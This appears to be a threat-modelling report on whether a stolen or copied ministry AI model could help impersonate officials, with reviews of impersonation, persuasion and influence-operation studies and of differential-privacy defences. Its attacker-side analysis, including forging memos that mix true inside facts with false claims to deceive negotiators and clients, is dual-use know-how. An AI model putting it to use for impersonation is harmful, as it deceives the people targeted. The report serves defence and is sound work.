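| Style | Speeches, articles, press releases | How the minister writes to colleagues and friends |
| Opinions | Announced positions, voting record | Positions the minister has not announced |
| Private facts | Almost nothing | Meetings, names, figures, shared history |
| Consistency over a conversation | Earlier interviews to draw on | Past exchanges with this particular person, and what happened today |

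How well an imitation passes also depends on who is judging. Luc Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, argues that any rating of an imitation must specify the judge and how long they talk to it. Brunet expects style and general attitudes to satisfy a stranger in a short exchange, while memory matters more in longer ones. Over months, judges would notice that the imitation doesn't change as the person does. The paper reports no experiments, but other studies support its claim that strangers are easy to satisfy.

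### Writing in someone's style

Published text can be enough to reproduce a style if there is plenty of it and the imitator fine-tunes a model on it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked AI models and writers from leading US creative writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models had only instructions and examples, 28 expert readers from the same kind of programme judged the model's passage closer to the author's style about 29% of the time. This rose to 74% when the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, which they did for 30 authors. Among 516 general readers, it rose from about half to 80%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning reversed expert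 readers' preference for human writing.

The competing passages came from other writers imitating the author, so the study shows that a fine-tuned model can beat trained human imitators, but it doesn't show that the model could pass as Han Kang. Much like these authors, a minister with many years of speeches on record has left plenty of public text to train a model on, so a thief would gain little by stealing more examples of the minister's public style.

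Models do much worse when they have only a few samples from an ordinary person. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, had six models imitate 100 Amazon reviewers, then used a program that compares writing styles to check whether each imitation could be by the same author. Three of the models, including GPT 5.2, never succeeded. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 1.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 32.5%. Most people would presumably be harder to imitate, because the researchers picked reviewers with unusually consistent styles. The study used models available in January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

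Gemini's higher score came largely from copying. In each of two runs, its reviews repeated about 700 sentences from the samples word for word, while the reviewers' own texts repeated only 58 sentences from one another. Copying would matter less in an imitation of the ministry's press office, because press offices routinely reuse their own sentences.

Formal writing is also easier to imitate than casual writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested imitations of about 400 everyday authors. A program trained to recognise authorship accepted about 96% of the imitated emails as the work of the right author, but only about 19% of the blog posts. However, it also accepted about 85% of emails from models that had seen a summary of the content but no sample of the author's writing, so much of the apparent success came from the content and the conventions of email.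 Giving the models more samples, up to ten, made little difference.

### Holding the same opinions

An early study suggests that the public may not notice when an imitation differs from what the person really said. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, took 520 answers that 112 public figures gave on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. Half of the speakers were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people and doctors. GPT-4 Turbo impersonated each speaker and answered the same questions, given only a short public biography of that person.

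A representative sample of 948 British adults then rated the real and imitated answers, without knowing that a model had written any of them. They rated the imitations higher for authenticity, coherence and relevance. The gap in authenticity was 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary) when people saw one answer at a time, and 0.22 when they saw the real and imitated answers side by side.

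The participants paid some attention to who was speaking. They rated real answers 0.46 standard deviations less authentic when the answers were attributed to the wrong person. But they judged that about half of the imitations differed in content from the real answer, and whether an imitation differed had almost no relation to how authentic it seemed to them.

The comparison favoured the model in some ways. The real answers were transcripts of people speaking under pressure on live television, while the model produced tidy prose. It rarely wrote phrases like "I think" and often repeated the words of the question, but participants didn't seem to mind. They also had no reason to suspect a fake, and people who were warned might read more carefully. An answer that differs in content from the real one may still fit the speaker's views, since a politician can defend the same policy in several ways.

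Imitations can also get a person's position wrong. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) describes models that explained a politician's vote with plausible details from that politician's life while arguing for a position the politician had not taken. Readers may not be able to recognize such a text by its style. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) found that ChatGPT-4 used similar rhetorical strategies to politicians, though more uniformly, and that readers would struggle to see the difference without a detailed analysis.

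#### Does knowing more about a person help?

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether private information about someone helps a model predict their opinions. They created digital twins, models set up to answer as a particular individual, by giving a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, finances, reasoning and background. They then compared the twins' answers with those of the real people in 19 new studies.

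| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer was to the person's on the answer scale. A model with no information about the person can still score well. If most people answer 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, a model that always answers 5 will rarely be far off. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers match who answers higher or lower than others, and it remained weak even with all the private answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from personality questionnaires, where low average error often meant only that the model reproduced typical scores.

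An earlier study by Park and colleagues had more encouraging results. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from interviews reached an accuracy of 0.83 on a standard US social survey, compared with 0.74 for twins built from demographic facts. These figures are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview data isn't public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions.

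A thief may care mainly about that overlap. A single recovered memo could state the ministry's next position on steel tariffs, which hundreds of facts about the minister's character would probably not reveal.

### Fooling people who know the person

Friends and colleagues are much harder to fool. The largest test is *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). Each of its 114 judges knew at least one of the 12 people the models imitated, as an acquaintance, close friend or family member. Most judges were computer science students in their early twenties. Judges chatted by text for three minutes with either the real person or a model, then decided which it was.

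All the models drew on the person's private messages. Some were large commercial models that received a sample chat. Others were copies of a small open model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, that the researchers had fine-tuned on those messages. Most of the models could also consult a "memory" of summaries of past conversations.

| Who was chatting | Conversations | Judged to be the real person |
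|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 93 | 5.41% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 90 | 12.50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 96 | 25.00% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 94 | 25.43% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memory | 111 | 35.14% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the full set, no memory | 93 | 42.11% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the full set, with memory | 108 | 44.44% |
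| The real person | 285 | 70.53% |

The judges knew they might be talking to a machine, and they mistook the real person for one in about three out of ten conversations. The best model passed much less often than the real person, but more often than one might expect with judges who knew whom it was imitating.

How often a judge texted the person was a better predictor of detection than how close the two were. Even friends and siblings struggled to spot the model if they rarely texted the person. Judges reliably exposed the models by asking about current events or the person's surroundings, which the models had no information about. A model with web search could now answer questions about current events, but it still wouldn't know about the person's surroundings, such as the view from their office.

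#### What was the private data worth?

The difference between 44.44% and 25.00% mainly compares fine-tuning with prompting, and imperfectly, because the underlying models were different. It doesn't measure the value of private data, since the prompted models had private data too. No model in the study worked from public text alone, so the study doesn't show how much worse such a model would have done.

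The comparisons among the fine-tuned models are more useful. Among those with memory, the pass rate rose from 25% to 44% as the number of training examples grew. Adding memory to the model with the most training raised the rate by only about two percentage points, well within the margin of error. Memory seemed to help in conversations about the person's life, where the average humanness rating rose from 3.50 to 4.17 out of 7. On general topics, the rating fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.19. The models sometimes inserted remembered details where they didn't belong.

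The private messages therefore seem to have helped mostly by teaching the models how each person chats. Someone who steals the ministry's model would lack this help, because briefing notes don't show how the minister texts a colleague. The thief might learn the quota figure and still sound wrong to the minister's private secretary.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct contest between the real person and an imitator. The researchers built a system from ten years of one author's personal messages and tested it on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. Each judge chatted with two players at once. When the players were the author and the system, judges correctly picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When they were the system and a friend pretending to be the author, judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds.

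Neither result differs reliably from a coin toss, but this isn't strong evidence that the friends were fooled. With only 20 rounds, 13 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate between about 43% and 82%. The game also gave players a topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, partly to stop judges from asking about things only the real author would know. It therefore mostly tested style and personality.

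Wellyanto and colleagues also describe the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances of a volunteer ranked possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The imitations did not convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Fine-tuning worked better for everyday chat, while looking up old messages worked better for personal opinions and preferences.

### Keeping up the act

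In a conversation longer than three minutes, a model has to keep producing replies that fit the person and recall what the person has said before, and current models have difficulty with both. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides imitation into six abilities and reports that models did best on vocabulary and opinions, and worst on tone and on recalling details from the person's past. Its models could draw on the person's earlier posts or conversations, while Peng and colleagues asked digital twins about new subjects, which may explain why the results for opinions seem to conflict.

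Models were also better at recognising a person's reply than at writing one. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the real reply out of four options 76% of the time. When Claude wrote the reply itself, another model judged it the best match for the person, ahead of three decoys, only 48% of the time. Guessing would give 25% in both cases.

The best evidence on officials comes from *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, in which Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) simulated US Supreme Court justices to help lawyers practise. Human raters compared possible next remarks from a justice and chose the more realistic one. The best simulator won 55.6% of its comparisons, counting ties as half a win, while the justices' real remarks won 41.1%. Real justices spend some of their time on procedure, and raters may have found sharp legal questions more realistic than remarks about scheduling.

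The simulated justices did much worse when the lawyer behaved outrageously. Even the best objected to breaches of courtroom decorum less than 40% of the time. When the lawyer made political provocations or suddenly argued for the other side, they objected less than 10% of the time. They also asked fewer kinds of question than real justices, and most had trouble following a long exchange. The underlying models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current, and newer ones may be less agreeable.

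A journalist who doubts that they are really talking to the minister could therefore propose something the minister would never accept and see whether they get an objection. But the weaknesses that show up in conversation offer little protection against a forged statement or press release, because readers can't question it.

### What would a copied assistant carry over?

No published experiment seems to have tested imitation by a model built from stolen or leaked parameters. All of these studies built their imitations from text, survey answers or messages that the researchers already had. It is therefore unknown whether a stolen model would imitate the ministry better than a model built from its website, and the table is inferred from how the two kinds of copy work.

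| Feature of the ministry's assistant | Copy trained on its answers | Leaked weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and manner of refusing | Mostly | Yes |
| Standard answers | Those the attacker collected | Yes, as of the date of the leak |
| Internal terms | Only if they appeared in the answers | Those the model learned in training |
| Unpublished facts | Rarely | Some, mixed with errors |
| Records the assistant looks up in a database | No | No |
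| Later revisions | No | No |
| The ministry's web address and verified accounts | No | No |

The missing records would matter most to people with business at the ministry. If an exporter asked the copy whether their licence had been approved, it could only refuse or make up an answer, because the real one is in a database, not the model. An exporter who knew the real status would notice at once. Someone who asked how to apply for a licence would probably get the usual answer in the usual tone, and would have to check the web address to spot the fake.

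A copy might also give different advice from the original assistant in unusual cases. *StyleRec* (2025) cites research suggesting that rebuilt models have difficulty reproducing how the original makes decisions. Few people would have the original's answer to compare.

An institution's assistant may be easier to impersonate than a person. In IMPersona, overly polished and enthusiastic replies exposed the prompted models, but people expect a ministry's chatbot to sound like that. An imitation of the chatbot also doesn't have to pass as human or fool friends who know how the target texts.

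*Identity Lock* (2025) considers an organisation that fine-tunes a model on private data through an outside platform, then loses control of the password-like key that gives access to it. An attacker with the key could use the real model, including any later revisions, which is better than having a copy. The attacker would lose access as soon as the organisation cancelled the key.

Private facts the attacker recovered would matter mainly when the target is an insider. An allied negotiator who already knows the ministry's quota offer might take the correct figure as proof that a message is genuine, but would immediately notice a wrong one. A member of the public couldn't tell whether the figure was right.

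## What would a rebuilt model add to an influence operation?

A stolen model helps an influence operation only if it provides something the operators couldn't get more easily from a public model and public text. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) lists four things propagandists need: a model that writes realistic text, access to that model, a way to spread the text, and an effect on the audience. The table applies this list to an attacker who has the trade ministry's model.

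| Need | Available without theft | What the ministry's model might add |
|---|---|---|
| A model that writes realistic text | Commercial chatbots and downloadable models | The ministry's terms, templates and standard answers |
| Reliable access to it | An ordinary account or a downloaded file | Nothing that a downloaded public model lacks |
| A way to reach people | Social media, news outlets, websites, email | Almost nothing |
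| An audience that the text affects | Arguments and facts from public sources | Inside facts that some readers would recognise |

### Getting and running a model

In early 2023, Goldstein and colleagues mentioned theft as one way propagandists might get a language model, and running one well still took technical skill. That obstacle has mostly gone. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) ran four small models on consumer hardware, including one that comes with Google's Chrome browser, and asked them for political replies in assigned voices. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal.

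An attacker who runs a model on their own computer also avoids a provider's monitoring. Olejnik argued that covert operators could not safely rely on hosted models, because the provider might discover and expose them. But anyone who downloads a public model gets the same privacy without stealing anything.

Theft might save the attacker the work of collecting the ministry's speeches and answers and fine-tuning a model on them, but the saving is probably small. Much of the work that operators give to AI doesn't involve imitating anyone. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that ran invented immigrant personas and used ChatGPT to format data, write code for automatic logins and polish work reports.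 A general-purpose model would do these jobs at least as well as one trained on trade briefings.

### Operations that borrowed identities in 2026

In August and October 2026, OpenAI reported on three operations that are the closest documented cases to an attack with an impersonation model, because they used false or borrowed identities.

#### An institute with borrowed experts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community and gives an address in Israel. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute and very likely belonged to operators in Russia. The institute's website listed famous scholars, including Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama, and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles the site linked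 to its experts and found 34 of them elsewhere on the internet. One article, on migration, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

Jessica Brandt adds in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied that it was a partner. The institute published a statement that disputed Le Monde's reporting on the case but did not address UNICEF's denial.

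The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts, and OpenAI's models did not write the website's articles. Few people saw the posts, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the Russian operators.

#### A research centre and a fake education authority

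OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers a second Russian operation and an Iranian one. The Russian operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre recruited local researchers who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published was those researchers' own work. The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

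The best-known incident involved schools in Peru. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a hero to some Ukrainian nationalists, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. The story reached the Polish newspaper Myśl Polska in July, according to Disinfo Digest's *„Dark Clark”. Piskorski, Braun i rosyjska prowokacja* (2026). A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

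The operators used a fake email address for this deception, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They may have exaggerated their part in it. OpenAI found that they took credit for other events they had no part in, and warned against taking the operators' internal reports at face value.

#### Seven journalists who did not exist

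The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch articles, mostly about the conflict between the US and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles in about a dozen outlets. NPR cites a count of at least 21 in the Middle East Monitor, which later removed the invented journalists' author pages. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a firm for hire, but could not identify the firm.

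Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that ChatGPT helped the operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He said a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do that a few years earlier.

#### How far did they reach?

OpenAI rated the operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six levels and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

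| Operation | Identities it used | Main use of ChatGPT | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Real scholars and organisations | Social media posts | Low end of 3 |
| Social Research Center (Russia) | An invented organiser, unwitting employees, an education authority | Internal reports | 5 |
| Fake journalists (Iran) | Seven invented authors | Polishing articles and pitches | 4 for articles, 2 for social media comments |

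The Russian centre was the first operation OpenAI had rated at level 5. NPR attributes the high rating to a politician's response. The response shows that the story spread far, but not that it changed anyone's opinion of Ukraine.

None of these descriptions mentions a stolen or rebuilt model. The operators used ordinary ChatGPT accounts and hid their location with VPNs. But this is weak evidence that nobody uses stolen models, because OpenAI finds operations through activity on its own service and would probably miss one that ran a stolen model on private computers.

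Theft also seems unlikely to have helped them much. The Burke Institute's operators needed respected names and scholarly articles, both of which were public. The Iranian journalists were invented, so there was nobody to imitate. The Peruvian deception most resembles an attack on the ministry, and a model trained on the education authority's letters might have made the emails more convincing. But at least one school seems to have complied without such a model. It is unclear how many others ignored the emails, and better imitation might have persuaded some of them.

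Distribution seems to have mattered more than the quality of the text. In a 2024 report carried by LAist, Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said that AI does not solve the problem of getting content in front of people "in a way that seems credible". Bot Mutiny reports that, among the 30 operations OpenAI has exposed, those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* describes operations that used AI to pose as people and institutions, some of which mass-produced low-quality content and got very little engagement. A stolen model has no followers, press contacts or web address, so it would not solve this problem.

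### Does the choice of model matter?

If one model can play a role about as well as another, there is less reason to steal a particular one. Olejnik tested this by giving each of his four models the same eight personas, which were short descriptions of a political position, communication style, tone and attitude. One was a far-right speaker who is aggressive and sarcastic. The models wrote replies to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They answered the original post in one condition and the comment that had changed the poster's mind in the other.

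Another run of Qwen3, one of the four models, scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the persona's style, tone and politics. The models' average scores ranged only from about 3.9 to 4.4. Olejnik then averaged the scores for each combination of persona and model. The choice of model accounted for at most 5% of the variation in these averages, both for fidelity to the persona and for adherence to its ideology. Differences between the personas accounted for most of the rest.

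The ideology scores show this most clearly. In replies to a counter-argument, the models' average scores ranged from 3.9 to 4.1, while the averages for the eight personas ranged from about 3.5 to 4.6. But some of the spread between personas comes from the scoring formula, which gives extra points for forceful language and partisan cues, and these fit a moderate persona less well.

Arguing also made the extreme personas more extreme. Depending on the model, Olejnik's method classed 42% to 64% of their replies to the original post as strongly ideological, compared with 69% to 85% of their replies to a counter-argument.

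These results suggest that an attacker who wants a consistent political voice would gain more from a better description than from a different model. But the study had no human judges and didn't measure persuasion, so it doesn't show that readers would find the replies believable. Qwen3 was both the judge and one of the tested models, but this is less of a concern because its own replies received the lowest fidelity scores.

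A bigger limitation is that the personas were political types, not real people or institutions, and all four models were general-purpose, with none fine-tuned on material such as a ministry's papers. In the studies of particular authors and friends, fine-tuning made a large difference when the imitator had enough of the person's writing. Olejnik's results therefore weaken the case for stealing a model for its general writing ability, but they provide little evidence about the value of any private material it has learned.

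### How much can a model change people's minds?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which almost 77,000 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average.

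Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The effect rose to 10.6 points when the models were told to focus on facts and evidence. About 40% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later.

Public models may already be as persuasive as an operation needs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beat a group of expert human persuaders that included four world champion debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested commercial models from four companies on more than 6,000 people, and notes that the previous generation of models had already surpassed human persuaders.

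#### Is a specialised model more persuasive?

Goldstein and colleagues left open whether propagandists would do better with a specialised model than with a general one. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the answer depends on how the model is specialised. They trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose the replies. This increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points on average. It raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the much larger GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the models to copy successful conversations had no detectable benefit.

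The reply-choosing model learned from more than 56,000 conversations in which the researchers had measured how people's views changed. The trade ministry's memos and letters contain no such measurements. A model trained on them might sound more like the ministry, but there is no reason to expect it to be better at changing minds.

The same experiments give a rough idea of what someone would gain by stealing a larger model. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training computation would make a model 1.6 points more persuasive. A revision can add more than that. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. An attacker who wanted the later version could have paid to use it instead of stealing it.

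#### Does persuasion work outside a survey?

People in these experiments were paid to have a political conversation they might not otherwise have had. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant, and 3,160 registered voters in three US states took part after using it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

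| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The assistant had few chances to persuade. The researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings, but 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the assistant mention basic income. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations per person, which is still only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. When the assistant did mention basic income, it was usually in passing.

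This result suggests that an attacker would struggle to gradually change users' politics through an assistant they trust. The participants knew the assistant well and had come to trust it slightly more before the persuasion began, but their views hardly changed.

A copy of the ministry's chatbot would differ because people would come to it specifically to ask about trade. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test closer to this case. They paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant, and told some of the assistants to present social media more positively. Those assistants shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced assistant, and by 0.10 three weeks later. An attacker with a copied trade chatbot might therefore do better than the main result suggests, if people used the copy instead of the original.

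### Does it help to know about the reader?

Some private data concerns the people an organisation deals with. If the ministry had trained its model on letters from exporters, an attacker might recover details about those companies and use them to tailor messages.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that this kind of personalisation helped very little. They gave the models each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some tests details such as age, gender and party. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point, and the average was 0.43. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added about five times as much.

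Other researchers see much larger benefits. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, and cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. That would raise a 50% chance of persuading someone to about 64%. But the experiment seems to have compared personalised GPT-4 with human debaters who had no personal information, so the figure also includes the difference between GPT-4 and a person. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, and notes that other large studies found little benefit over a good general prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate is the better guide for political arguments because it comes from a very large sample and a direct comparison.

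Wrong details can make a personalised message less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Attacks on fine-tuned models often recover real facts mixed with plausible errors, so an attacker who used everything they recovered could write a less persuasive message than an attacker who used none of it.

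These experiments all tested the use of information about the reader, but most of the information in the ministry's model is about the ministry itself. Nobody seems to have measured how much more readily people believe a message when it contains true inside facts about its supposed sender.

### The case that theft adds little

Even if every attack in the earlier steps works, a sceptic can still doubt that theft matters for influence operations. The public can't check a quota figure, so an attacker who wants to mislead them can make one up. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when the researchers told it to focus on information. If a stolen fact were no more persuasive than any other claim, adding one would make little difference.

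In the same experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The models apparently persuaded people despite making inaccurate claims, so true inside information looks even less necessary for persuading a general audience.

An attacker who broke into the ministry's files could take the memos, which are complete, dated and correct, and would have little use for a model that reproduces them imperfectly. Recovering facts from a model makes sense mainly when the weights are easier to get than the documents, for example if the ministry publishes its model or sends it to partners but keeps its papers private.

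Criminals also make a business of impersonating institutions without a special model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to support several kinds of fraud, including schemes in which the group posed as law enforcement.

### The case that it matters for insiders and clients

The threat is more serious when the attacker wants to deceive a few people who know the ministry well. For example, an allied negotiator might trust a message saying that the ministry has decided to delay the next round of steel talks if the message included the correct quota offer and the internal name for the talks.

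Several of the sceptic's arguments don't apply to this case. The attacker doesn't need a large audience, so distribution is much less of a problem. The persuasion experiments measured changes in political views, but the attacker only needs the negotiator to believe one false statement and act on it, for example by cancelling a meeting. Similarly, nobody had to win the Peruvian schools over to a view of Ukrainian history, because they apparently thought they were following an instruction from their education authority.

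Clients are similarly exposed. An exporter who gets a message with the right case officer, product code and internal form number has good reason to trust its instructions. A model could also answer the exporter's questions in the ministry's usual manner, which a single forged letter can't do.

Inside details could also make fake leaks harder to deny. When the Russian operators circulated invented documents in Latin America, officials could call them false. If a forged memo included the ministry's real quota offer among its false claims, the ministry could not honestly deny all of it, and correcting only the false parts would confirm the offer.

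The main weakness of this case is that insiders also notice mistakes and outdated figures, and either would make them suspicious. If each recovered detail had an 80% chance of being right, a message with three of them would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one error. The attacker could reduce this risk by using only one detail, or only details confirmed elsewhere, but then the model would contribute less.

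The danger of such a message depends on whether the recipient checks it with someone else. A negotiator who treats the quota figure as sufficient proof may be deceived, but calling a colleague at the ministry before cancelling the meeting would probably expose the deception, however accurate the message's details are.

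## Which protections work, and at what cost?

To harm the trade ministry through a model update, an attacker has to get access to the model, extract something useful from it, and make someone believe the result. Most protections work against only one of these steps, so the ministry would have to combine several.

### Training with noise

Differential privacy is the standard way to guarantee that a finished model reveals little about any one training record. As Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues explain, it changes each training step:

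1. Calculate a separate gradient for every record in the batch, such as a passage from a memo.
2. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that exceed a fixed length. If the limit is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Divide by the number of records and use the result to update the weights.

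Clipping stops any single record from moving the weights far, and the noise hides the small movement that is left. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible models, the guarantee is

Pr[training on D gives a model in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in O] + δ.

Here ε is the privacy budget and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.1, so adding one memo can make any outcome at most about 10% more likely. If ε is 5, a value that several experiments use, adding one memo can make an outcome up to about 148 times as likely, which is a weak guarantee.

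*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an attacker can't weaken the guarantee by processing the finished model, for example by subtracting the public base from it, but that privacy losses accumulate when an owner trains on the same data repeatedly. If the ministry trained four quarterly versions on the same memos with ε = 5 each time, the simplest bound on their combined privacy loss is ε = 20. The bound also grows when several records contain the same secret, reaching 10ε for a phone number in ten memos.

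The ministry can hope to hide each paper in an update, but not what the papers have in common. Suppose it hid all the papers together with ε = 0.1, so that nobody could tell the new model from one trained without them. If a model trained without the papers would state the new position on steel once in 1,000 attempts, the updated model would do so at most about 1.1 times in 1,000. Staff see the same answers as attackers, so they couldn't use a change too small for an attacker to detect.

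### The cost in accuracy

In the 2020 study, differentially private training stopped the snapshot attack but made the models much less accurate. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained models on newspaper text containing a phrase they had planted 50 times. Accuracy at predicting the next token fell from about 23% to 11.89% with ε = 5, and to 13.34% with ε = 111. The phrase's differential score fell from 3.94 to almost zero, but the models had learned too little to leak much. They mostly predicted the most common word of each type, such as "is" where a verb was needed.

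Newer models keep more of their ability. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four models with 1 or 2 billion parameters. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, each between 1 and 50 times, then prompted the models with the words that preceded each one. After ordinary training, Llama 3.2 revealed 64.4% of the secrets that occurred ten times, and Gemma 2 revealed 88.1%. After training with differential privacy at ε = 5, the four models revealed none in 9,600 attempts.

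The table shows how much this lowered scores on two tasks from the same training data. Random guessing would score 25% on identifying news topics and about 33% on judging whether one sentence implies another.

| Model | News topics, ordinary | News topics, private | Implication, ordinary | Implication, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
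| Gemma 3 | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Google used differential privacy in VaultGemma's original training too. *VaultGemma* (2025) points out that private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, though that is enough for the ministry if its base model is public.

Clipping without noise barely reduced accuracy, but its protection was erratic. It cut Llama's leakage to nearly zero for secrets that occurred ten times, but Llama still leaked every secret that occurred 50 times. Gemma 3 leaked 83.3% of the secrets that occurred 50 times with clipping, compared with 61.7% without it.

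The zero in 9,600 result is encouraging, but the attackers only queried the fine-tuned model, without comparing it with its base. The formal guarantee also covers such comparisons, but it is too weak to be useful for a secret with 50 copies, whose budget is 250. Noor and colleagues also warn that larger models or stronger attacks might leak more.

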